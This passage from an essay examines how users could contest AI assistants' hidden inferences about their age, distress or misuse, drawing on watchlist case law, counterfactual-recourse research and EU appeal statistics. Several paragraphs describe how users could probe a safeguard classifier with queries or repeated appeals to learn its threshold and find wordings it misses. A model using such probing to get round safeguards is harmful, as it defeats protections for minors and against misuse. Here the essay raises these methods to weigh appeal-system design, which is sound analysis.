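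Four of the remaining plaintiffs argued that the new procedure was still too secretive. They lost in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), but the Ninth Circuit held that the government may withhold a reason only if it is classified and truly affects national security, and if no milder measure, such as a summary, would be safe. One plaintiff had received a single sentence about the "nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen, which the court accepted after the government explained itself in secret.

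A single sentence of notice can be enough to get a mistake corrected. The D.C. Circuit's *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026) mentions a man named Tarhuni, who learned that officials were worried about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He described in detail what he had done there, and the government took him off the No Fly List.

Saad bin Khalid, the petitioner in the 2026 case, learned less from his summary. It referred to an association with a terrorist organisation that it did not identify, and to his candour in an FBI interview when he was 16 or 17. He denied any such association and said he had answered truthfully. He also suspected that his estranged mother had made unreliable statements about him, but he could not check. The judges read the secret evidence and ruled against him in April. Their ruling may well have been right, but neither he nor the public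 can tell.

The government is still much more secretive about the larger watchlist. It generally does not disclose whether someone is on it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas in *Kovac v. Wray* (2023). Passengers cannot tell from extra airport screening either, because officials screen people for many reasons. A ChatGPT user who gets an unusually cautious reply has much the same difficulty telling whether it reflects an inference about who they are.

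Being on that list can affect more than flights. Bin Khalid said it had delayed his wife's visa. In the D.C. Circuit's *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), a majority held that he could not challenge his watchlist placement in a lower court while the no-fly order stood, because winning there would also undo that order. Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran's Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025) reports that Saadiq Long says he could not get credentials he needed to work as a truck driver. These cases support giving people access to important stored labels, since the harm may appear where they would not think to look.

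Figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggest that complaints sometimes work. HSToday's *GAO* reports that Americans made roughly 20,000 complaints through the programme between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist, and 88 of those (30%) ended with the person's removal from it. That percentage is not the list's error rate, because people who complain are not a random sample and officials may remove someone for reasons other than an error.

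The constitutional rules bind the government and not OpenAI, so these cases matter to a chatbot user only for their reasoning. Providers can justify more secrecy about their signals, because an attacker can rephrase a prompt or open another account, whereas a traveller cannot easily change who he is. But a traveller at least knows that he did not get on the plane. A user may not know that her message went to another model, so she has a greater need for notice of the action.

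It also doesn't matter much that routing is temporary. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the no-fly list and argued that this ended his lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same conduct. Likewise, a user whose original model returns after one message can expect another switch if she writes something similar.

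### What happens when people get a notice?

Users say they want to know more, even when they accept arguments for secrecy. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots. About 73% agreed that publishing the prompts could create security risks, and 57% agreed that people could misuse them. Yet 89% wanted some transparency, including 21% who wanted it only in certain situations.

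The survey participants' preferences fit the idea of notifying users of consequential changes. Some saw little need for notice in routine chats but wanted it for legal, medical or financial advice. Others became curious when a chatbot refused an innocent request. More than half wanted to be able to find the information in their settings. However, the survey asked about instructions that apply to everyone, and people may feel differently when an assistant makes a guess about their own age or mental health. It also measured what participants said they wanted, which may not match what they would read.

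*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested how explanations affect trust by giving 103 students on an online course different amounts of information about how an algorithm had calculated their grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were given an explanation of the procedure. Adding more detail reduced their trust again. This supports short notices for people with an unwelcome result. But trust is a doubtful measure of success here, because the teacher ought to trust the age label less once she knows about it.

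Notice can also change users' behaviour. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts. When moderators explained why they had removed a post, the user who wrote it was less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from humans, which is encouraging for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

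The Reddit study was observational, and moderators may have given explanations to the people most likely to listen. Fewer removals could also mean that some users had learned to hide what they were doing, which is what defenders of silence fear. A provider could investigate this by showing a notice to a random half of the users it routes to another model. It could then compare how many users in each half add useful context, how many stop talking and how many rephrase a dangerous request until it gets through.

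## What must an explanation contain for a user to challenge the inference?

The teacher learns from a short notice that ChatGPT has classified her as a minor. To challenge the label, she also needs some idea of what might be wrong with it. Computer scientists have mostly worked on recourse rather than challenges, and they most often use counterfactual explanations.

### The smallest change that would alter the result

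Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, imagine a bank that refuses someone a loan and tells him he earns £30,000 but would have got the loan if he earned £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result in future. The bank has to reveal only how the result depends on facts about the applicant, not how its model works.

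To produce the statement, a computer looks for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the person's real input x but makes the model f give the desired result y′. It solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises inputs that miss the desired result, and the second penalises distance from the real input. In practice, the computer raises λ step by step until the result is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and her co-authors suggest

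d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people usually differ on feature k. A change therefore counts for less if the feature varies a lot anyway. This distance also favours answers that alter only one or two features, which are easier to read. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of work in the field still considers only the closest alternative.

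Suppose that an age classifier used three features, with invented weights:

score = 0.5 × H + 0.4 × E + 10 × N.

H is the percentage of a user's messages that concern homework, E is the percentage she sends in the evening, and N is 1 if her account is less than two years old and 0 if it is older. Anyone who scores 60 or more gets the teen version.

| Feature | The teacher | Her points | A typical adult | Their points |
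| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homework (H) | 70% | 35 | 10% | 5 |
| Evening use (E) | 80% | 32 | 40% | 16 |
| New account (N) | Yes | 10 | No | 0 |
| Total | | 77 | | 21 |

The teacher has to lose just over 17 points. She can't make her account older, but she could cut homework to 35% of her messages or evening use to 37%. If the median absolute deviation is 10 percentage points for homework and 20 for evening use, the homework change has a distance of 35/10 = 3.5 and the evening change 43/20 = 2.15. The evening change is smaller by this measure, so her counterfactual explanation would be that the service would have treated her as an adult if she had sent only 37% of her messages in the evening.

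### Changes a person can make

The teacher is in class for most of the day, so she may not be able to do this. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* offers a way to restrict the advice to changes that are open to the person:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

Here, a is the change, +1 is the result she wants, and A(x) is the set of changes available to someone with features x. For a linear model like the one above, a computer can find the easiest change in this set that gives her that result, or prove that none does.

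If the teacher can't reduce her evening use below 60%, the smallest change left is to go down to 60% and also cut homework to 51% of her messages, which would bring her score to 59.5. So the advice is to log on earlier and ask less about homework.

How much a person has to change to get a different decision can depend on who was in the training data. In one of the paper's experiments, a credit model was trained without anyone under 35. The median young adult it turned down had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles to get approved, compared with 14 percentiles for a model trained on all ages. Teachers could face a similar problem if an age classifier's training data included few adults who discuss homework all evening.

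In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) make a serious moral case for recourse, starting from the fact that a person's plans depend on one another. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, and the car to reach the job that supports her family, so refusing the loan upsets far more than her finances. They cite a study in New Jersey in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences lost their jobs.

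Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people need to know they could get bad decisions reversed in a range of circumstances, not just in one case, much as a friend is someone who would still help if helping became inconvenient. Without that assurance, it makes little sense to plan far ahead. They add that readers who prefer Kant can reach the same conclusion from human dignity, which involves choosing one's own goals and directing one's own life.

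This argument supports letting users challenge the inference at least as well as it supports advising them on what to change. A teacher who plans a term's lessons around ChatGPT wants to know that she can get the adult version back if she loses it. A dependable way to prove her age would assure her of that, whereas changing how she uses ChatGPT might stop working as soon as OpenAI updated its classifier.

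### Why the advice is worse than it looks

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that people can change the features a model uses only by doing things, and one action can affect several features. A loan applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise his income also resets his length of employment, so the bank may refuse him again.

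The teacher could have the same problem. Suppose that of every 100 messages she sends, 70 are about homework and 80 are sent in the evening, including all 30 that aren't about homework. She hears that evening use counted against her, so she stops sending those 30 private messages. The remaining 70 are all about homework, and 50 of them are still sent in the evening. Her score rises from 77 to about 89.

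A provider could give better advice if it knew more about her life. Barocas and his co-authors call this the autonomy paradox, because a company would have to intrude on people's privacy to give them useful choices. OpenAI would have to know that she is a teacher to realise that she can't easily stop asking about homework, and if it knew that, it would have little reason to think she was 15.

A provider also has some choice in what it reveals. Compared with a typical adult, the teacher gets 30 extra points for homework and 16 for evening use, yet the closest counterfactual involves only evening use. If the provider gave the principal reasons, as in credit law, homework would come first. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation built around what is easiest to change can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on something a person can't change, such as her race.

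The model may also change before the person has finished following the advice. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter's group wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the bank had since updated its model. A bank might be able to accept that rule, but an age-prediction service could not, because a 15-year-old who moved her homework questions to another chatbot would then be entitled to the adult version.

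The literature on recourse recognises the danger of changing a prediction without changing the fact behind it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish recourse from tricks such as putting on a smile in a video interview because the scoring software rewards it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* suggests showing people only changes that are likely to improve the true outcome as well as the prediction, such as paying off debts.

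For age, that filter would remove everything, since new habits don't change a person's age. They only teach people to imitate the adults in the training data. *From Explanation to Recommendation* argues that recourse is a problem of recommendation rather than explanation. That seems right, but the teacher did not ask for a recommendation. She wants OpenAI to accept that it made a mistake. Her date of birth on an official document would establish this, but it is not among the features that the search can alter.

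### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it gets the facts wrong, as the teacher's label does, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision that the true probability p(x) and the threshold τ would justify. The second kind of error can arise because the provider doesn't know p and sometimes doesn't know the user's true features x, so it has to compare τ with p̂(x̃), a model's estimate based on the features x̃ in its records.

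A counterfactual can seem to prove that a decision is epistemically contestable. A model that Freiesleben's group trained on German credit data refused an applicant who requested a loan of 1,344 but would have approved him for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money should not turn a bad risk into a good one, so the applicant might reasonably conclude that the bank should have approved him.

However, the bank could have made its mistake about the larger loan. Freiesleben and his co-authors prove that if two very similar cases deserve the same decision and get different ones, at least one of the decisions must be wrong, but not necessarily the one in the case at hand.

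An adaptation of one of their examples shows why. Suppose each user has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability that she is a minor, and the threshold is 0.5. A faulty model labels users as minors only if x is between 0.25 and 0.75. A user at 0.74 gets the teen version and discovers that she would have got the adult version at 0.76. She is right that this is absurd, but her own label is justified because 0.74 is above the threshold. The model should have given the user at 0.76 the teen version too.

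The paper reaches similar results for two other popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear model around a case to show which way each feature pushed the result, and Anchors searches for a rule that almost always produces the same result nearby. Even when people's intuitions about what should matter are correct, a conflict between those intuitions and one of these explanations shows only that the model is wrong somewhere. Most models are wrong somewhere, so this is a weak reason to overturn a particular decision. It might still be a reason to look at the decision again, which is all Huang and Grote require of evidence that triggers a review.

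### Three kinds of evidence that could overturn a label

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by a provider's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a decision. These kinds of evidence work differently for the teacher and for the user from whose message about her divorce ChatGPT inferred acute distress.

A company that trains a classifier makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers the training starts from. Other choices would have produced a model that was about as accurate overall but labeled some people differently. If 7 out of 10 such models label the teacher a minor and 3 do not, her label could easily have been different.

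Freiesleben's group derives a lower bound from this. If her recorded features are correct and the company has no reason to prefer the model it picked, the probability that the model gave a label her features don't justify is at least the smaller of the two proportions, here about 30%. Of the 10 models, 3 are wrong if "minor" is the justified label, and 7 are wrong if "adult" is.

This would be useful for a borderline case, but the teacher's may not be one. If 95% of people with her habits are minors, all 10 models could classify her as a minor even though she is 30.

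The woman writing about her divorce may benefit more from this test, because it doesn't require a document and she has none to offer. If half of the equally good models classify her message as unremarkable, the provider has little basis for keeping a note about her mental state. Agreement among the models would prove less, because they may all have learned from the same people's judgements about which messages sound distressed, and would then share those people's mistakes.

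The teacher could argue that a feature value is wrong. If the service has stored the wrong time zone for her, perhaps only 20% of her messages are really evening ones. Evening use should then have added 8 points instead of 32, which would have given her a score of 53 and kept her in the adult version. The provider can't easily resist this argument without casting doubt on its own model.

A user can challenge an inference only if she sees the information the service used. A counterfactual explanation is a poor substitute. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the mistake if the bank mentioned that ratio in its explanation, but it might mention something else. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is right.

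When an assistant infers that a user is distressed, the important input is the text of the conversation, and the most likely mistake is about who wrote the words or whom they describe. A user might have pasted in a letter from her sister, or a safety summary might have recorded a teacher's question about a pupil as a statement about the teacher. If the explanation identifies the passage, the user can point out the mistake, and a reviewer can check it by reading the conversation.

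**Evidence the model never considered.** The teacher's passport belongs here. Freiesleben and colleagues call it overruling evidence if the original features X put the probability above the threshold, but X and the new evidence E together do not:

P(minor | X) > τ, but P(minor | X, E) ≤ τ.

How much evidence she needs depends on the threshold. Suppose her habits make it 95% likely that she is a minor, which is odds of 19 to 1. She then shows that she has a school staff email address, which adults with her habits are 50 times as likely as minors to have (another invented figure). The odds fall to 19/50, or a probability of about 28%, so the label should be removed if the threshold is 0.9 but not if it is 0.1. If she instead shows a passport that adults are 10,000 times as likely as minors to be able to show, the probability falls to about 0.2%, and the label should be removed at either threshold.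 A provider that sets a low threshold to protect children therefore requires stronger proof from adults, and it should tell them so.

The paper offers a proof that a provider with ideal predictions makes no more mistakes on average when it considers additional evidence. The proof holds for a threshold of 0.5, but not always for a lower one. With a threshold of 0.1, extra evidence might lead the provider to flag a group of whom only 15% are minors, so it would mislabel more people in total while missing fewer children. The proof still works if the provider counts the harm from its mistakes instead of their number and has chosen the threshold to minimize that harm. A provider of age prediction probably cares more about the harm anyway.

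The most obvious new evidence against an inference of distress is the user's own word, but it is weak evidence. Suppose a classifier puts the probability that a user is in acute distress at 50%. If 60% of the people it misreads say they are fine, and 40% of people in real distress say the same, then her saying so lowers the probability only to 40%. Earlier messages in which she calmly discusses the divorce and asks about lawyers might lower it further. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the user and the provider both want the correct answer, and leave cases where their interests conflict to future work. A person in danger who wants to be left alone and a 15-year-old with her sister's passport are both hard cases for their account.

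### Should users be able to question the model?

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, although they agree that the single closest one is not enough. They discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To build a discrimination case, he would want to know whether he would have got an interview with a better test result. But an employer could instead truthfully tell him that he would have got one with a PhD.

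Counterfactuals that help people contest decisions tend to involve features they can't change, while recourse needs features they can. Wachter and colleagues, for example, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average predicted score. For both of the Black students among their five examples, that change included being white. This shows that the prediction depended on race, which the students could cite in a complaint but couldn't change. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race made no difference.

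A provider could not list every counterfactual that might matter, because features can matter in combination and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. For example, changing only a person's race or only their gender might have no effect, while changing both would. A company that listed only a few counterfactuals could choose the least embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own queries to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited "what-if" access, mainly so that people can check whether a wrong feature value changed the result.

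The teacher could use such queries to ask whether she would have kept the adult version if the service had used her correct time zone, or if it had excluded the pupils' essays she pasted in. The woman writing about her divorce might suspect that her dialect triggered the flag, and ask whether the classifier would also have flagged the same message in standard English. A different result would be strong evidence that the classifier had used something that should not have affected its output. It would also be easier to interpret than a difference between two chatbot answers, which can arise by chance.

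Someone trying to evade a safeguard could also use the queries. If the service in the example returned exact scores, a user who knew her own score and asked for three others, changing one feature each time, could work out all the weights. If it returned only "minor" or "adult", she could still look for the point at which evening use stops counting against her by halving the range each time. Seven queries would locate it to the nearest percentage point, and three would narrow it to a range of about ten points. A limit of three therefore offers some protection, but teenagers with several accounts or a group chat could pool their results. Huang and Grote acknowledge that queries can reveal a model or private data and that people may use what they learn to manipulate the result.

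How well queries suit an assistant depends on what a user could gain by misleading it. For age inferences, queries are mostly unnecessary because the teacher can get the label removed by proving their identity, without learning how the classifier works. For misuse, queries would come close to giving attackers a free way to find the version of a request that the classifier misses. They seem most valuable for distress, where a user has no documents to offer as proof and may well suspect that the classifier has misunderstood her language. But a person at risk could also use them to learn how to avoid an alert to her family. A sensible compromise would be for the user to suggest queries and for a reviewer to run them, then tell her whether they revealed a mistake without giving her the scores.

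Case workers would be expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so a provider could reserve them for serious consequences, such as a lasting note about someone's mental health or the loss of an account. Few people would need one for a single routed message.

### What should the explanation say?

For age, the explanation should list the facts the teacher can check and the evidence that would overrule the estimate. It might read: "We estimate that you are under 18, partly from the topics and times of your messages. You told us you are 30, and we have your time zone as Sydney. Proof of age will override our estimate." OpenAI already mentions topics and times on its help page, so repeating them reveals little. The provider should add how often the people it flags turn out to be adults. It can leave out the weights, the threshold and the closest counterfactual, which would help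 a 15-year-old much more than they would help the teacher.

When a system infers **distress**, the explanation should identify the passage and how the system interpreted it, for example as a statement by the user about herself. Like the trusted-contact alert, it should describe what she wrote, not how she feels: "We read this message as describing thoughts of self-harm." Even this wording could upset someone, so the provider could put it behind a link. She should also be able to read any note the provider has stored.

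For **suspected misuse**, the developer needs to know which rule OpenAI thinks they broke, roughly when, and in which project. The developer whose appeal OpenAI rejected without identifying the prompt, rule or behaviour had no specific accusation to answer. If OpenAI named the project and the rule, an honest developer could send a contract or the site owner's permission. The provider can reasonably withhold the exact words that triggered the classifier, because an attacker could rephrase them. But it should say that it has withheld something, so that the user doesn't mistake a partial explanation for a complete one.

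The provider can be much more open about expertise and similar guesses in a stored profile. If an assistant has decided that a user is a beginner at chemistry, it can show her the conversations that led to that conclusion. She may recognise a question she asked on behalf of a pupil. The provider has little reason for secrecy, since a beginner who evades the label only gets answers too advanced for her to follow.

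Explanations are hardest to write for attributes that the language model picks up by itself, such as a user's class or ethnicity. The provider usually doesn't know whether these attributes affected a particular answer. A plausible guess could be worse than no explanation, because the user might waste her challenge on something that made no difference. The provider can admit that it doesn't know, publish the results of tests in which only the cue to the attribute changes, and offer the user a new answer based on what she chooses to say about herself.

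## Who should decide an appeal, and do appeals correct errors?

With a decent explanation, the teacher can say why her label is wrong, but somebody then has to decide whether she is right. Social media companies already decide appeals against their moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of those decisions.

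Appeals therefore change many decisions, but it is harder to establish whether they change the right ones, and how much of this evidence would apply to a guess about someone's age or state of mind.

### Should a person or a model review the appeal?

European law does not let platforms decide complaints by automated means alone, presumably because a person may notice what a machine missed. The evidence that people do this is mixed. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had online participants make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with an algorithm's help. The participants could not judge how accurate the algorithm's predictions were, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better or less when it performed worse.

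De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) got a more encouraging result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They studied staff at a child-welfare hotline whose software had miscalculated some families' risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline staff had a caller's account to consider, while the online participants had only a short list of facts. If so, giving the reviewer information the classifier lacked may matter more than having a human reviewer. An employee who sees only a high score and the words "homework, evenings" has little reason to disagree with the label.

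Software can read the date of birth on the teacher's passport in seconds, and a human reviewer would add little unless the software fails. The appeal from the woman writing about her divorce depends on what she meant. A model might judge this well, but it could repeat the classifier's mistake if it was trained on the same examples. A human reviewer would have to read a very private conversation, so she should be able to choose between the two.

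If a model rules instantly on appeals over suspected misuse, attackers have another system to experiment on. They could submit 100 cover stories and keep the one that works. Automated appeals also harm honest people. Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* describes the barriers that activists, sex educators and others met when they used automated appeals to try to recover deleted posts and accounts.

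### Should the reviewer be independent?

A reviewer who works for OpenAI has some reason to defend OpenAI's classifier. In the EU, people can take disputes with social media platforms to independent bodies, usually for free, and the platforms cover the costs. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million internal complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The independent bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them.

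Much of the gap probably comes from missing evidence, so it does not prove that platforms are lenient when reviewing their own decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions by one of these bodies, of which 88% went in the user's favour. In most of those cases, the platform had not sent the disputed content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. For account suspensions, which are closer to what an assistant provider does, the figure was 35%, based on fewer than 150 decisions.

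A default ruling may not help the user much, because the rulings are not binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that complainants to User Rights, a body in Berlin, got what they wanted 69% of the time for TikTok and less than 7% of the time for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in making platforms comply, but the difference between the two companies is too large to dismiss.

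The independent bodies have interests too. Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* notes that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. A body that earns fees from disputes also has a reason to attract more of them. These interests don't show bias, but they are a good reason for the bodies to explain their decisions publicly.

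Privacy is the main difficulty with outside review of an assistant's decisions. Black Belt News Network reported that YouTube at first sent Appeals Centre Europe no content and argued that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two later agreed on how to share data. YouTube's objection would be much stronger for a conversation about a divorce than for a video that was once public. Outside review therefore seems best suited to serious consequences, such as a lost account, and should require the user's consent. In misuse cases, reviewers would also have to keep the evidence secure, since it might include prompts that still work.

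### Who has to prove what?

If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user. This puts the burden on the company that holds the evidence, and it works well when the dispute is about a particular post. For example, TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the Centre read the post and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the ruling.

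A developer accused of "cyber abuse" could reasonably get the same treatment. If OpenAI cannot show a reviewer the prompts it objected to, it should withdraw the warning. Attackers would gain little from this rule as long as OpenAI keeps its evidence.

Like credit law's rule on entries that nobody can verify, this rule would not suit age prediction, because every 15-year-old who appealed would win. The teacher should have to give some evidence, but the provider should accept several kinds and tell her in advance what would be enough.

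Neither the user nor the provider can prove much about whether the user was distressed. If the user's words do not clearly support what the provider recorded, it seems fair to delete a lasting note but to tolerate one unnecessarily careful reply.

### What happens while she waits?

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision. Many cases need much less time. At User Rights, platforms corrected their own decisions early in 35.8% of completed cases, after receiving the complainant's explanation. The rate was above half at one platform and around 2% at another, so early correction depends heavily on whether the company is willing to reconsider.

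If an appeal lifted the teen restrictions immediately, teenagers who disliked them would appeal. The protections against self-harm material should probably stay until the user shows some evidence of her age, which should take minutes. If it takes longer, the provider could at least turn off the homework reminders, since missing one does a child little harm.

Similarly, a suspected attacker could continue with ordinary programming while a reviewer considers the security requests. But a provider cannot take back an alert to a user's mother, so the review should come first, as it does with OpenAI's trusted contacts, unless waiting would put someone's life at risk. Until a review is complete, the provider should avoid the mistake that would be hardest to undo.

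### What may the appellant see?

A person can receive a full explanation and still lack the means to contest the result. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but can't check the calculation, compare herself with similar people or find out what would have changed the result. Stewart identifies five points at which a challenge can fail, and each has a counterpart for AI assistants.

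| Failure | What it could look like for an assistant's user |
| --- | --- |
| Opacity | ChatGPT switches models and does not say so |
| Explanation without evidence | The teacher hears that evening use counted against her but cannot see which time zone the service recorded |
| Evidence without a forum | She finds the wrong time zone but has nobody to tell |
| A forum without standards | She can email an objection, but nobody has said what would make it succeed |
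| Standards without remedies | A reviewer agrees with her, and the label stays |

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in seven areas including jobs, housing, credit and criminal justice, to test how much access to evidence matters. Claimants with at least partial access succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), compared with 1 of 11 (9%) for those without. Among claimants with access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Four claimants received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

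Stewart acknowledges that these percentages almost certainly reflect which cases reach court. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may both persuade a judge to order disclosure and win in the end. He therefore presents the study as a diagnosis of where challenges fail and does not claim that access causes success.

Even as a diagnosis, Stewart's analysis has problems. He coded all the cases himself. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are likely to have better cases anyway. His counts are also inconsistent, since another of his tables has 13 resolved cases without access. He discusses a case about LinkedIn salaries as one where access was not enough, but his database lists it as having no access. There are so few cases without access that one or two errors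 matter.

Stewart's classification of the cases against platforms is doubtful too. Stewart counts *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh* among six that failed despite full scrutiny of the algorithms, but courts dismissed both before the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal records. The study still supports the modest conclusion that people rarely win when they cannot show how a system treated them, though that was plausible without the numbers.

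### Would a right to test the system work?

Stewart proposes a right to test the system that made the decision. Within 30 days, the person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their case and see each score. In his example, Maria, who is 58, applies for an engineering job and scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator, though Maria would not automatically get the job.

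This goes further than the limited queries that Huang and Grote suggest. It would suit hiring better than age prediction, because Maria can show that the software responded to something irrelevant, whereas the teacher's homework questions are evidence that a user is a pupil.

**Secrecy.** Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to map a complicated system. That is probably true, but a user needs only one set of habits or one wording that works to evade a safeguard, and seeing a score after each attempt would make it easier to find one. Stewart partly accepts this and would require fraud and abuse detection systems to use licensed representatives, delayed access or tests run by regulators. OpenAI's age prediction and misuse detection belong in that group.

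Testing also requires old records. Stewart wants organisations to keep logs for three years and to test the version of the model that made the decision. That seems reasonable for a job application, but a user who has sent a message about suicide may care more about having it deleted than about being able to test the decision two years later. A provider could keep the message for a short appeal period and extend this only if the user appeals. Comparing the user's case with similar ones would raise a further privacy problem, because those cases are other people's conversations.

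The cost is harder to estimate. Stewart notes that about 4% of Americans with active credit files dispute something each year, and puts the handling cost at $5 to $10 per dispute. If a provider flagged 10 million accounts a year (an invented figure), 4% of their owners appealed, and each appeal cost $10 to handle, the provider would pay $4 million. But the 4% includes people whom no lender has refused, so a much larger share of flagged users could appeal, and having someone read a long conversation costs more than processing a form.

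Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that if a company can't give people enough support to contest a decision, it may be questionable whether the company should automate that decision. This is a good argument against closing accounts automatically, but a less convincing one against age prediction, because the alternative might be to demand identification from everyone.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

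The people who complain about a platform's decisions are not a random sample, so a platform that reverses 39% of complaints has not necessarily made the wrong decision 39% of the time. As an invented example, suppose that two services each flag 1,000 people as minors, and that their reviewers never make a mistake.

| | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 50 | 500 |
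| Wrongly flagged adults who appeal | 20 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged minors who appeal | 20 | 50 |
| Appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Wrongly flagged adults who never appeal | 30 | 450 |
| Successful appeals as a share of everyone flagged | 2% | 5% |

Both services reverse half of their appeals, although B makes ten times as many mistakes. In general, let e be the share of flags that are wrong, a the share of wrongly flagged people who appeal, and b the share of correctly flagged people who appeal. With perfect reviewers, the reversal rate is

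e·a / [e·a + e′·b], where e′ = 1 − e.

Unless every flag is right or every flag is wrong, this equals e only if a and b are the same. For age checks, a and b would be very different. Few 15-year-olds will send in a passport, so nearly everyone who completes the appeal will be an adult, and nearly every appeal will succeed no matter how accurate the classifier is.

Dividing successful appeals by everyone flagged is just as misleading in the other direction, because it understates errors. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* relays TikTok's figure that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were later confirmed as accurate, but in the same period TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it resolved. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report* (2023) described appeal outcomes as the relevant measure of its automated moderation. If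 TikTok still measures accuracy this way, it counts a wrong removal as correct unless somebody appeals. By that standard, Service B would be 95% accurate even though half of its labels are wrong.

### Who appeals?

In that half-year, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU and handled about 15.4 million complaints, or roughly one for every seven removals. The comparison is loose, since people also complain about other decisions. Very few users then go to an outside body. Across the largest platforms, they submitted 14,989 such disputes, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. Some of the others probably accepted the platform's answer, but Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, says platforms do too little to tell users that it exists.

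Some people may expect an appeal to be pointless. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment in which people contested social media moderation through different forms of appeal. Compared with having no appeal, none of these forms made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Many participants objected to other things besides the decision, including the use of automation and the system's inconsistency.

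The experiment, now six years old, measured perceptions, so it does not show that appeals fail to correct mistakes. An appeal that restores the teacher's account is worth having even if she still resents the process. In later workshops, users wanted representation, better communication and compassion (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021, *Contestability For Content Moderation*), but a better appeal form provides little of this.

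Providers also have to deal with people who appeal too much. The largest platforms imposed about 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, nearly all of them on YouTube. An assistant provider would need some limit to stop attackers from using appeals to test the classifier. But a developer who keeps getting flagged by mistake has to keep appealing, so the limit should count only unfounded appeals.

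### When is an appeal the wrong tool?

An appeal depends on someone noticing a mistake and thinking it worth contesting. Appeals fail when an assistant gives slightly worse answers to thousands of people because of how they write. Few of them will notice, and the loss to each may be too small to justify the time an appeal takes.

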